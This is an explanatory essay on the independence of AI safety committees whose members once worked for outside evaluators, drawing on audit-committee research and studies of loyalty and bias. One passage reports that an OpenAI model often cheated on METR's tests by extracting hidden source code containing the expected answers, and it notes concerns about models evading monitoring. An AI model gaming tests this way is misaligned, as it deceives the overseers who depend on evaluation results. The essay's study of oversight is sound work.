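# Independence of AI safety committees: what happens when members have worked for the outside evaluator

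## Committees, evaluators and the ties between them

A safety committee oversees an AI company's safety decisions, such as the release of a model. It is a committee of the company's board or of the board of a body that controls the company. Its members do not run tests themselves, so they depend on what the company's managers tell them and on reports from external evaluators, which are outside organisations that test the company's models or safeguards. Some members used to work for, advise or govern the evaluators whose reports they now read, which may affect how hard they question the evaluator or management. For example, the OpenAI Foundation has appointed Paul Christiano to its safety committee, and METR's *Paul Christiano* describes him as a former technical adviser and board member of METR, a nonprofit that tests OpenAI's models.

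The closest evidence comes from the auditing of company accounts. A publicly traded company has an audit committee, the board committee that appoints, pays and questions the firm that audits its accounts. Former partners of audit firms often sit on these committees, and sometimes they oversee the firm they used to belong to.

### Who appoints, pays, informs and questions whom

In a company audit, managers prepare the accounts, an outside firm checks them, and the audit committee oversees the firm. The US federal rule, eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, makes a listed company's audit committee directly responsible for appointing, paying, retaining and overseeing the audit firm. The firm reports directly to the committee, which must resolve any disagreement between the firm and the managers about financial reporting. The committee may also hire its own lawyers and advisers,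 and the company must provide the funding that the committee decides is appropriate.

AI companies have the same three parties, but they are connected differently. OpenAI's arrangements are partly public. In May 2024 its board formed a Safety and Security Committee that included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Later that year OpenAI said the committee would become an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, with three other members and without Altman. The Decoder's *New oversight committee gains power to delay OpenAI releases over safety concerns* reported that senior managers brief the committee on the evaluations for major releases, and that the committee, along with the full board, can delay a release. It is now a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

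The evaluator's contract is with the company. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside teams that run their own tests on early versions of a model, reviewers who check the company's methods, and subject experts who try the model on tasks from their field. All of these assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. The contract excerpts in the same post, which call the tester "Supplier", require OpenAI's written approval before research is published and give the safety committee no role in the process.

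A newer arrangement, embedded assessment, does give the committee a role. Staff from an external evaluator work inside the AI company for a time, with agreed access to internal material. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for this arrangement because earlier outside tests mostly reached models through external interfaces, while the risks also depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. In November 2026, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

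*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms under which staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to catch deception and manipulation by its models. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and decides on any request for more access. A dispute about access or redactions goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce may also take concerns directly to the committee, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

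The public will receive less than the committee, because OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information and Transluce may not publish any results on models that exist only inside the company. The committee members may be the only people outside management and Transluce who read the findings on those models. If they fail to ask a question about those findings, no journalist or rival researcher can ask it instead.

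### Where the comparison with auditing is weak

Audit committees and AI safety committees both depend on specialists whose work they cannot repeat, and both stand between those specialists and managers with a stake in the result. The evidence on audit committees is therefore relevant here, though it may not apply in at least four respects.

Much of the worry about auditors starts with money, because the audited company pays the audit firm, even though the company's audit committee sets the fee. Lee and Crenshaw, two commissioners of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, called the conflict of interest in this model obvious and inherent. They added that the four biggest firms had come to earn close to two-thirds of their revenue from consulting, tax and other non-audit work. AI evaluators are often unpaid. OpenAI offers all its assessors compensation, which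 it says never depends on results, and some decline it. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks.

An AI evaluator cannot test an unreleased model unless the company gives it access, and the company decides how much to give. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and that it chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not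 yet on the approved list.

An audit committee member who favours the audit firm can help it keep the client and the fee. On a safety committee like OpenAI's, management signs the agreements with evaluators, so a member who favours the evaluator would more likely believe its report too readily or support its requests for more access.

Auditors work under rules on independence, quality control and audit method, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects their work (SEC, 2021). OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, though there are many drafts. The company offered its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) as a contribution to "emerging standards". In September 2026 it published four areas and seven principles that it wants assessors to work to, as reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin,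 2026). Transluce, an evaluator, will document its working conditions against a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, the body behind the open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories. So the company under test and the organisations that test it are writing the standards, and nobody comparable to the audit inspectors checks the work.

An audit committee member can ask whether the firm followed the auditing standards and get a meaningful answer. A safety committee member has to judge the evaluation method itself, and the people best able to do that have often worked on such methods. The experience that raises doubts about a member's independence may therefore also give the member the expertise the committee needs.

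The last difference is in what the committee receives. An auditor issues a formal opinion on the accounts, but evaluators of AI models usually issue no equivalent, and METR's report on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol shows how imprecise their findings can be. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

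METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, since OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review did not lead it to change any conclusions. Apollo Research's assignment is closer to an audit opinion. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess, including that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers. OpenAI may still request redactions of the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable.

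### Going easy on the evaluator, and siding with it against management

Scrutiny here means the questions, challenges and demands for more work that a committee puts to an evaluator or to management. Scrutiny of the evaluator and scrutiny of management are easy to confuse, but a tie to the evaluator can affect each separately.

A committee member who used to work for an outside evaluator might go easy on it when the committee receives a report like METR's on GPT-5.6 Sol. The member might accept the evaluator's judgment that the model is within the state of the art without asking how much that judgment depends on the company's own benchmark scores. In the same report, METR also complained that outsiders cannot check whether models are learning to evade monitoring unless they have deep access to internal systems. The member might press management hard for that access. The same person could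 therefore be soft on the evaluator and tough on management, and a colleague who watched only one of those exchanges would notice only one of these effects.

Which of these matters more depends on what the evaluator found. When the evaluator is alarmed and management disputes the finding, trust in the evaluator and a readiness to take its side both push the committee towards caution, which is good if the evaluator is right but causes unnecessary delay if it is wrong. When the evaluator is reassuring and management welcomes the finding, there is no side to take, and the tie can only leave the committee with one fewer person to question the finding. The risk from a member having worked for the evaluator is therefore greatest when everybody in the meeting agrees, which is also when the meeting is least likely to leave a trace.

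Having worked for an evaluator could also make a committee member more critical of it than an outsider would be, because the member knows where its methods are weak.

The audit rule requires the committee to resolve disagreements between auditor and management, so those disagreements are a natural place to look for side-taking. Transluce's terms create a similar opportunity at OpenAI. No comparable procedure reveals leniency towards the evaluator.

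### Kinds of tie

"Used to work there" covers very different histories. Four things about a tie seem to matter most:

- **Role.** An employee did the evaluator's work and had colleagues there. A partner of an audit firm co-owned it and shared its profits, a position with no close equivalent at a nonprofit evaluator. A board member answered for the organisation's direction, an adviser may have done no more than comment on research plans, and a founder may see the whole enterprise as a personal achievement.
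- **Recency.** A member who left last spring probably still knows the people who wrote the report. After ten years the staff and the methods may both be new.
- **Work on this company's evaluations.** A member who helped design the tests now under discussion is in effect reviewing their own work. One who worked only on other companies' models is not.
- **What remains.** Some people leave with nothing outstanding. Others keep a pension, a paid advisory role, a close friendship or a spouse on the staff. A tie of this sort is a present interest, whatever the date on the resignation letter.

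The federal audit rule bars members of a company's audit committee from accepting any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company, including fees that go to a member's spouse or to an accounting firm in which the member is a partner. This would disqualify a current partner of the company's auditor, but not a former one. Stock exchanges and companies address former posts in other ways, such as a look-back period (the number of past years in which a tie stops a director from counting as independent) or a cooling-off period (the time that must pass between leaving one post and taking another).

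A tie to the evaluator also differs from a tie to the company. The federal rule applies mainly to ties to the company, and besides the ban on fees, it bars members from being affiliated persons of the company. Altman had a clear current tie when he sat on the 2024 committee, since he was helping to oversee safety decisions for which he was responsible as chief executive. A past job at the company is a weaker tie, but it would tend to make a member favour management, whereas a past job at the evaluator would tend to have the opposite effect. If a member has held both jobs, the two influences might cancel out, or one might be stronger on some subjects and weaker on others, and readers can't tell which from a list of former employers.

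### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. *A Refresher on Auditor Independence* (2026), from the Texas accountants' society TXCPA, defines the first as the auditor's "mental objectivity and impartiality" during an engagement, and the second as avoiding situations that a reasonable and informed third party would see as impairing that objectivity. Both definitions can be applied to committee members. A member is independent in fact if no tie or interest has altered their judgment, and independent in appearance if they have no tie that would lead an informed outsider to doubt it.

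The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, its rule of 2000, bases the appearance test on what a reasonable investor who knows all the relevant facts and circumstances would conclude, not on what just anyone might think. It explains that appearance matters because objectivity "rarely can be observed directly", so investors' confidence rests largely on what they perceive. It also quotes the US Supreme Court's warning that an audit might lose its value if investors came to view the auditor as the company's advocate.

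Outsiders can check whether a member appears independent because ties leave records. A biography, an employment contract or a conflict disclosure will show whether a member once advised an evaluator, when the role ended and whether any financial tie remains. Independence in fact leaves no such record. Direct evidence occasionally turns up, such as a message in which a member promises to go easy on old friends, and the SEC's test allows for such evidence. Without it, an outsider would have to know what the member would have asked if the tie had never existed. Even complete minutes would not settle this, because a member who asked the evaluator no questions may have been deferring to former colleagues or may have known the method well enough to see that it was sound.

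Researchers can still compare groups of committee members, and auditing offers two unusually well-suited groups. An affiliated former partner is an audit committee member who was once a partner of the firm that now audits the company. An unaffiliated former partner was once a partner of a different audit firm. Both know how audits work, but only the affiliated one has worked for the company's current auditor. If companies with affiliated former partners on the committee differ from otherwise similar companies with unaffiliated ones, the tie is a plausible explanation and auditing expertise is an unlikely one. Such a comparison can reveal a tendency across many committees, but it cannot establish whether any particular member's judgment was free.

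## Theories of why a past role might change scrutiny

Comparing affiliated with unaffiliated former partners could show that the tie matters without showing why, and the right remedy depends on the reason. Banning payments does not address a bias that comes from friendship. A cooling-off period may help if the member's loyalty fades with time, but it does little if the member is defending a test they designed.

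To act on a flaw in a report, a committee member has to notice it and then press the evaluator or management about it. In research on auditing, *Measuring audit quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng) cites DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. For a committee member, let q be the chance of noticing a flaw and s the chance of pressing the issue after noticing it. A past role could change either one. A low q makes the member more likely to miss a flaw and sincerely believe that the report is fine, while a low s makes the member more likely to let a flaw pass after seeing it.

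### Identification with the old organisation

Organisational identification is the degree to which a person sees an organisation's successes and failures as their own. The concept comes from social identity theory, developed mainly by the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner. They argued that people define themselves partly by personal traits and partly by the groups they belong to, and want to think well of those groups because the groups reflect on them. In laboratory studies, people favoured members of their own group even when experimenters had openly assigned the groups at random, membership was anonymous and nobody stood to gain.

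*Social identity theory and the organization* (Ashforth and Mael, 1989) applied the theory to workplaces. It distinguished identifying with an employer from agreeing with it or being committed to it. A person can identify with an employer while disliking its strategy and its bosses. Someone who stays because the job suits their career can move to a rival without regret, but someone who identifies with the organisation loses something by leaving. A former partner who complains about the old firm may therefore still feel hurt when an outsider criticises it.

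A member who spent years at the evaluator might come to think of it as "we". A flaw in its report would then feel like the member's own failure, so the member would read the report charitably and accept explanations that a stranger would question. The member would also defend the report if management attacked it. In the studies that Ashforth and Mael reviewed, people favoured their own group more as the threat to it grew, so this defence should be strongest when management is most hostile.

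People tend to identify more strongly with a group that has distinctive values, prestige and visible rivals. Ashforth and Mael use distinctive values to explain the missionary zeal common in new and innovative organisations. A small nonprofit founded to test AI models for dangerous capabilities fits that description better than a global accounting firm does. If the theory is right, its former staff may be more attached to it than former audit partners are to their firms.

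Leaving the evaluator should weaken the effect. People with several identities usually rank them or keep them apart instead of merging them, and they can selectively forget an old identity when they take on a new one. Ashforth and Mael describe a worker who becomes a foreman and loses the values he had on the shop floor. They also cite the engineering chief at Morton Thiokol, which made the faulty rocket booster on the space shuttle Challenger. He dropped his opposition to the launch after colleagues asked him to think like a manager instead of an engineer. A committee member who has settled into the job of overseer might similarly stop thinking like the evaluator's employee.

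There are two reasons to doubt that time does this reliably. First, according to Ashforth, Harrison and Corley (2008), in *Identification in Organizations*, an identity affects thought and action only when it is salient, meaning relevant to the situation and important to the person. Members may hardly ever think of an old job at home or in most committee business, but a report from the old employer is a very strong reminder of it. Second, Ashforth, Harrison and Corley distinguish situated identification, a passing sense of belonging triggered by cues in the situation, from deep identification, which changes how people see themselves more generally. Deep identification is more likely to last after someone resigns.

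The other reason comes from a study of college alumni. Mael and Ashforth found that alumni identified more strongly with their college the longer they had studied there, but how recently they had attended had no association with identification. Having had a mentor made no difference either, which suggests that alumni were attached to the college and not to a particular person in it. Alumni have no professional duty to criticise their college, so the result may not carry over to committee members. Still, it suggests that researchers should record how long a member worked for the evaluator as well as how long ago they left.

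Identification might also improve scrutiny. In its summary of research on affiliated former partners, UC Davis gives one explanation for good results, which is that the committee and the audit firm have similar aims for financial reporting. Somebody who is proud of a firm because it catches errors may be the first to object when it does sloppy work, and may press management harder for the records the firm needs. *Where there is light, there is dark* (2016) reviews the harmful outcomes of strong identification and finds that they depend on conditions such as threats to the identity, the person's morality and their other identifications.

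Identification with things other than the firm complicates the comparison between affiliated and unaffiliated former partners. In *Back to the Future* (2024), Ashforth and Mael revisited their 1989 article and said they would now focus less on the organisation and more on other targets of identification, which they said often matter even more. A former audit partner may be more attached to the auditing profession than to the firm. A former partner of any firm could then be slow to accuse an auditor of bad work. Affiliated and unaffiliated members would share this reluctance, so comparing them would not reveal it.

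### Friends, favours and money

Friendship with an evaluator's staff is easily mistaken for identification with the evaluator, because a member who left it recently is likely to have both. Sluss and Ashforth, in *Relational identity and identification*, observed that research on identity at work had focused almost entirely on how individuals relate to a collective, such as a team or a company, and then examined how individuals relate to particular people. A member who goes easy on a report because an old friend wrote it should become tougher when the friend moves to another job, and might then go easy on the friend's new employer. A member who identifies with the evaluator may still go easy on its reports after all its staff have changed.

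A friend may notice the flaw but raise it privately instead of in the meeting, so friendship would mainly lower s. The effect is also hard to measure, because a private conversation might get the flaw fixed, and the minutes would then show no challenge even though the friendship had helped.

In the reciprocity theory, a member is lenient because they feel indebted to the evaluator's director for a job, a reference or a co-authorship, even if the two are not friends. The leniency should then depend on who did the favour and whether the member has already returned it. A member who was pushed out of the evaluator has no such debt and may have a grudge, which would make their scrutiny harsher.

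Money could also affect scrutiny, at least when the member is aware of the financial interest. A former employee may still receive a pension or an advisory fee, or may hope to go back. On this explanation, leniency should depend on the payment or the hope of returning, so it should end when the last payment clears or the member decides to retire, even if the member still remembers the evaluator fondly. Someone who has never worked for the evaluator but wants a job there should also be lenient. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) treats auditors' hopes of jobs with their clients as an obvious threat to independence. However, it concerns current auditors considering future jobs, and a committee member with no wish to return to the evaluator lacks that incentive.

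### Methods the member helped to build

Some members helped design the tests they now read about. They may trust a test because they know from experience that it works, or because admitting a fault would mean admitting their own mistake.

The mistaken kind of trust resembles escalation of commitment, the tendency to stick to a course of action because one has already chosen it. Moore and colleagues describe how this could ruin a company's audits over four years. In the first year, the auditor allows an accounting practice that barely complies with the rules. In the second, the client slightly breaks the rules, and the auditor ignores it to avoid having to explain the earlier decision. In the third, the auditor endorses a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and client are concealing the earlier violations together. Moore and colleagues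 offer this as a hypothesis about cases such as Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

A committee member might have first approved a test while working for the evaluator, when it was reasonable for an older model, and then accepted it again on the committee. Each time a new model makes the test less suitable, the member has more past decisions to defend. The resulting leniency should be tied to the test, so the member would be just as lenient toward a different evaluator that used it, and could be quite strict with the former employer if that employer had switched to another test.

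### Bias without intent

The explanations so far could all operate through deliberate choices. Moore and colleagues think deliberate corruption is the exception. They use the term "moral seduction" for a gradual build-up of pressures to slant a conclusion, which most professionals do not notice. They argue that a person with a stake in a conclusion attends to the evidence for it and is extra critical of the evidence against it, and so reaches the convenient conclusion while feeling scrupulous throughout. The auditing researchers they criticise had assumed that an auditor chooses between an honest audit and collusion with management.

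Two of the cited findings are especially relevant to committees. Even a superficial affiliation with one side led people to interpret ambiguous information in that side's favour. People also indulged their biases more readily when they only had to approve or reject somebody else's proposal than when they made their own. A committee member who receives an evaluator's finished report is likewise approving or rejecting somebody else's work.

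This kind of bias lowers q because the member never recognises the flaw as a flaw. It is compatible with explanations based on identification, friendship or money, since those supply the stake and moral seduction describes how the stake affects judgment. The competing explanation is a deliberate favour, and private opinions can be used to distinguish them, because a member doing a favour knows that the report is weak and would admit it in confidence. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that affiliation with an interested party influenced people's judgments even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Participants' public statements were consistent with their private judgments, which indicates that they believed their own biased assessments.

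The theory is a weaker guide to former employees because it concerns auditors under daily pressure from clients who can dismiss them and from partners who want more billable hours. A committee member who left the evaluator years ago and has no money at stake faces much less of this pressure. The bias is also hard to prove. If it is unconscious, there will be no incriminating email, so the absence of one doesn't show whether the member was biased. Moore and colleagues compare the difficulty to proving that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer.

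Researchers also disagreed about how much evidence was needed before changing the system. In a reply to the 2006 article, Nelson argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data first. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, answered that doing nothing was riskier. Their answer is about what to do under uncertainty, so someone could accept it and still think that the bias in a typical former partner is small.

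### Expertise and reputation

Expertise has the opposite effect, because it raises q. A former audit partner knows which estimates managers like to stretch and which checks junior staff skip when a deadline is close. A former evaluator of AI models would know how easily a badly built test makes a model look weaker than it is.

People can also use this knowledge to steer an evaluator. In *When the client is a former auditor*, Daoust and Malsch studied 36 former auditors who had moved to companies and now dealt with auditors as clients. The former auditors used their knowledge and connections in six ways: filtering information, bonding, teaching, coaching, questioning and monitoring. A committee wants its members to question and monitor, but someone who filters information decides what the auditor sees. Unlike committee members, these former auditors had their own accounts to get through the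 audit.

The prediction that affiliated and unaffiliated former partners have equal expertise is only roughly true, because an affiliated former partner also knows how the audit firm reviews its work and whom to call when an answer seems evasive. The American Accounting Association, reporting on the study *Affiliated Former Partners on the Audit Committee* (2019), stresses the value of a member with "personal, in-depth knowledge of the audit firm". If that is right, the tie brings both knowledge and loyalty, and the comparison measures their combined effect. That combination might produce the study's main results, which were fewer dismissals of the member's former firm and better audits.

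Time does not neatly separate loyalty from inside knowledge either. In University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Study Finds Audit Committees Not Compromised by Big Four Alumni*, two professors who worked on the research caution that rapid changes in audit technology may erode the benefit of knowing a specific firm's methods. Both could then fade together, and a member who left the evaluator ten years ago might be no better or worse on balance than one who left two years ago.

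Concern for reputation should raise s. Rothenberg notes the suggestion that where investors cannot successfully sue auditors, reputation is the auditors' main motive for doing good work. Committee members also have reputations to protect, and a member with a known tie to the evaluator has more to lose, because journalists will mention the tie prominently if a flaw comes out. Such a member might question the former employer harder than someone without a tie would.

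Moore and colleagues doubt that reputation is strong enough, because a scandal is distant and may never happen, while the discomfort of disappointing people one works with is certain and immediate. They do think accountability helps when people must justify themselves to an audience whose expertise they respect and whose views they cannot easily guess. Reputation should therefore matter most when the tie is public and outsiders can check the finding, and least when the finding will never be made public, as with Transluce's results on models that exist only inside OpenAI.

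Founders are a special case because their reputations depend partly on the evaluator's. This gives them a strong reason to find a report's mistakes before it is published, but also a reason to keep quiet about any that remain afterward.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these mechanisms can operate in one person, so a single comparison will rarely identify the cause. Changes in the member's situation are more informative. The table lists what each explanation implies when one part of that situation changes and the rest stays the same.

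| Explanation | The member's old colleagues leave the evaluator | The company switches to another evaluator | Ten years pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Leniency continues | Leniency ends | Leniency weakens, unless identification is deep |
| Friendship and favours | Leniency ends | Leniency ends, unless the friends moved there | Leniency weakens if contact lapses |
| Money or hopes of work | No change | Leniency ends | Leniency ends when the payment or hope does |
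| Trust in one's own methods | No change | Leniency continues if the new evaluator uses them | Leniency lasts as long as the methods do |
| General expertise | No change | No change | Skill slowly dates |
| Knowledge of one evaluator | Some knowledge is lost | Knowledge loses most of its use | Knowledge dates faster |

The table has no row for unconscious bias because the direction of that bias depends on the underlying interest. Comparing private with public judgments is the way to detect it. The table also omits reputation because reputational effects depend on publicity.

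When a company changes audit firm, a committee member who was a partner at the old firm loses the affiliation but keeps the same general expertise. The change is therefore an attractive test of whether affiliation itself affects scrutiny. But companies don't switch at random. They may switch after a quarrel or a bad audit, and some may never switch because a member is loyal to the current firm.

### Worse than whom?

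Even if a tie weakens a member's scrutiny, that member may still be better than the alternative. In an invented example, a committee reads 100 reports, 20 of which contain a serious flaw. A member pursues 20 × q × s of those flaws.

| Member (all numbers invented) | q | s | Flaws pursued, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without expertise | 0.30 | 0.90 | 5.4 |
| Affiliated expert, very reluctant | 0.60 | 0.45 | 5.4 |
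| Affiliated expert, somewhat reluctant | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7.2 |
| Unaffiliated expert | 0.55 | 0.90 | 9.9 |

The outsider notices few flaws but presses nearly all of them. The affiliated expert spots twice as many, so they can let more than half pass and still match the outsider, and they do better at any s above 0.45. To match the unaffiliated expert, however, the affiliated expert needs an s of 0.825, because inside knowledge raises q only slightly and so makes up for only a little reluctance.

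Between 0.45 and 0.825, then, a critic can be right that the affiliated expert is compromised compared with the unaffiliated expert, while a defender is right that they are an asset compared with the outsider. For a company filling a seat, the relevant comparison is with whoever would otherwise take it. A company that wants a former audit partner can look for one from a firm other than its auditor. AI evaluation is a younger and smaller field than auditing, so a rule against ties could leave a safety committee choosing among people who have never run an evaluation.

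The calculation favors the affiliated expert by assuming that the tie lowers only s. If moral seduction also cut q from 0.6 to 0.4, an expert with an s of 0.6 would pursue 4.8 flaws, fewer than the outsider. The calculation also omits false alarms. A member who challenges many of the 80 sound reports wastes the evaluator's time and may delay a release unnecessarily. An expert of either kind should do this less often.

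Having several members can help or hurt a committee's scrutiny. If the outsider and the somewhat reluctant affiliated expert serve together, and each finds and presses flaws independently, they pursue about 10.7 of the 20 flaws between them. But if the outsider drops every objection the expert does not share, reasonably deferring to the expert's knowledge of the evaluator's work, the committee pursues only the expert's 7.2.

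## Surveys and experiments on loyalty and judgment

The result in the invented example depended on q, the chance that a member notices a flaw, and s, the chance that the member then presses it. Researchers have measured two related things, how attached people stay to an organisation after leaving it and how much taking someone's side changes what they later believe. The participants were alumni, working auditors and paid volunteers. None of the studies counted the questions asked by members of a sitting committee, so even the strongest result makes weaker scrutiny plausible but doesn't establish that any real committee asked fewer questions.

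### Measuring attachment

A widely used measure of organisational identification comes from Mael and Ashforth's 1992 study of college alumni. Respondents rate how far they agree with six statements, and their combined ratings give a score. One statement, as reprinted in *How Ethical Leadership Promotes Knowledge Sharing*, is "When someone criticizes (name of school), it feels like a personal insult". Researchers fill in the name of the organisation they are studying. The employer version in *Environmental Corporate Social Responsibility and Workplace Pro-Environmental Behaviors* includes "when I talk about this organization, I usually say 'we' rather than 'they'" and a statement about feeling embarrassed by critical media coverage.

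In *Psychometric Evaluation of the Identification with the Country Scale*, Landabur, Escobar-Campusano and colleagues (2026) gave a version of the scale about Chile to 523 Chileans, most of them students. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others. The scale's reliability was high, at 0.87 out of a possible 1, and earlier studies had reported values between 0.74 and 0.90. This means the six statements measure roughly one thing, but it doesn't establish that a high score predicts what someone will do in a meeting. According to Landabur and colleagues, the scale predicts extreme acts on behalf of a group better than rival scales do, but judging a report leniently is a much milder act.

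A researcher could put an evaluator's name into the same statements and ask members of a safety committee to respond to them. The statement about criticism is close to what happens when a colleague attacks a report by a member's old employer. The survey would be a poor way to vet members, though, because they could easily see which answers would make them look compromised.

Mael and Ashforth gave their identification scale to 297 alumni of an all-male religious college. How recently the alumni had attended was not associated with how strongly they identified with the college, which suggests that this kind of loyalty can outlast membership. Alumni with higher scores also reported donating more to the college, being more willing to recommend it and participating more in its events. But both identification and support were self-reported, so alumni who like to present themselves as loyal would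 have scored high on both. Generosity also doesn't imply bad judgment, since a graduate can donate every year and still think the chemistry department is weak.

Iyer, Bamber and Barefield applied the idea to audit firms in 1997 and found that former staff who identified more with their old firm were more inclined to benefit it. Iyer and Raghunandan's later survey, *Gender differences in perceptions of accounting firm alumni*, asked former staff about ordinary benefits such as recommending the firm to friends and alerting it to opportunities or pitfalls. Women were less likely than men to do either, and rated the firm's training, counselling and staff evaluation lower. That fits the reciprocity theory, although the survey can't establish that the poorer treatment caused the weaker loyalty.

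These favours require almost no sacrifice from the former employee, whereas a committee member who lets a flawed report through risks their own reputation. Willingness to do the favours is therefore weak evidence of willingness to let a flawed report through.

### Former auditors and their old firms

For *Auditors' Employment With Clients And Interaction Their Former CPA Firm*, Iyer and Raghunandan (2002) surveyed former auditors who now worked for audited companies about a situation with more at stake, a dispute over the accounts. More respondents disagreed than agreed that they would find it easier to resolve a dispute if their old firm was the auditor. Men and those who had worked on the audit side of the firm were more likely to expect an easier time. Neither former rank nor time since leaving the firm was significantly associated with the answers.

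That last result matters because, as Iyer and Raghunandan note, earlier research had found that outsiders worry less about an auditor who left long ago or held a junior post. If the survey is right, rank and elapsed time may affect independence in appearance more than independence in fact. But a non-significant association doesn't prove that time makes no difference, and the respondents were only predicting how a dispute would go. They also had a reason to say no, since saying yes would imply that their auditor might favour a friend.

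In an experiment published in *Accounting Horizons*, managers at the four largest audit firms considered a hypothetical accounting question on which the client had taken a position (CPA Practice Advisor, 2018). When the client's chief financial officer was a former colleague from their own firm, 76% of the managers were willing to adopt the client's position, compared with 44% when the officer was not a former colleague. The effect persisted even when the officer had left the firm two years earlier.

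A difference of 32 percentage points is large, and it is in the opposite direction from what most of the surveyed alumni with an opinion had predicted. The two findings may be compatible, because people who benefit from leniency are badly placed to report it. A finance officer who wins an argument with former colleagues will probably think the argument was good, and may never learn that a stranger making the same argument would have lost.

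The researchers also cautioned that part of the effect may come from the former colleague's credibility. A manager who knows that the finance officer had the same training might reasonably give more weight to what the officer says. Some of the 32 points would then reflect sensible use of information and the rest loyalty, but the experiment did not measure how much each contributed. The same problem arises when a safety committee member trusts former colleagues at the evaluator.

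Committee members who used to work for the evaluator judge the work of those who stayed. The experiment also differs from this situation because it had a current auditor judge a claim from someone who had left. CPA Ontario, a Canadian accountants' body, points out that researchers and regulators have studied how the revolving door affects the auditor's judgment far more than how former auditors behave in their new jobs. Daoust and Malsch's study is among the exceptions.

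### Auditors who identify with a client

Alumni surveys connect identification with favours, and a separate line of research connects it with auditors' professional judgment. Auditors need to know a client well to understand its accounts, but familiarity also threatens their independence. *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity* (Bamber and Iyer, 2007) starts from this dilemma and models the relationship between auditors and clients in terms of identification. According to Öhman and Svanberg's (2015) summary of the result, auditors who identify more with their clients tend to accept the clients' accounting less critically.

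The finding also appears outside the big American firms. Svanberg and Öhman (2015), in *Auditors' identification with their clients*, surveyed 141 practising auditors at smaller firms in Sweden. Those who identified more with a client were more willing to accept its preferred accounting treatment. Identification was also linked to a wider set of acts that reduce audit quality. The nearest equivalent on a safety committee might be a member accepting an evaluator's spoken assurance that a test was sound instead of asking for the data.

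In surveys like this, cause and effect may be reversed. An auditor who has approved a client's accounts for six years might come to think of the client as "we" because that makes the approvals more comfortable. A company with honest managers and tidy books might also earn both affection and agreement without any bias. The association is still informative, but its size doesn't measure the damage identification does.

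The research is also relevant to committee members' ties to the AI company itself, which a list of former employers would not show. If auditors can come to identify with a company they visit a few times a year, committee members can come to identify with the company whose meetings they attend. A former employee of the evaluator might join the committee attached to the evaluator and gradually become attached to the AI company too. As that second attachment grew, they would scrutinize management less, whether or not they stayed attached to the evaluator.

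A sense of duty to the profession may counteract these attachments. Bauer, in *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*, notes earlier suggestions to that effect but adds, from social identity theory, that professional identity helps only if it is salient, meaning that it comes readily to mind. An auditor can be proud of the profession and still not think about it when dealing with a familiar client. If the same is true of committees, members' commitment to independent oversight does little unless something in the meeting reminds them of it.

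### Taking a side and then trying to judge

In an experiment, the researcher assigns the tie, so it is clear that the tie came before the judgment. Moore and colleagues ran three such experiments for their 2010 article on conflict of interest.

The first study used 139 auditors at one of the four largest firms, with an average of five years' experience. Nine later asked to have their answers excluded. Each auditor read five accounting cases for which the rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company under audit had hired them, and half imagined that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second group 21% (p = 0.037).

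This modest effect came from a very weak tie, a sentence on a questionnaire about an imaginary employer. The auditors also had reasons to be on guard. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". Their own valuations of the disputed items differed in the same direction, though the evidence is less clear. Moore and colleagues report that difference as non-significant (p = 0.081), but the test statistic printed beside it implies a p-value of about 0.046.

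The experiment gives no support to having committee members write down their own view before they read the evaluator's conclusion. That remedy is plausible if people are more easily swayed when they merely approve someone else's proposal. Half the auditors did something similar, working out the right accounting before they judged the company's version, but the order made no detectable difference.

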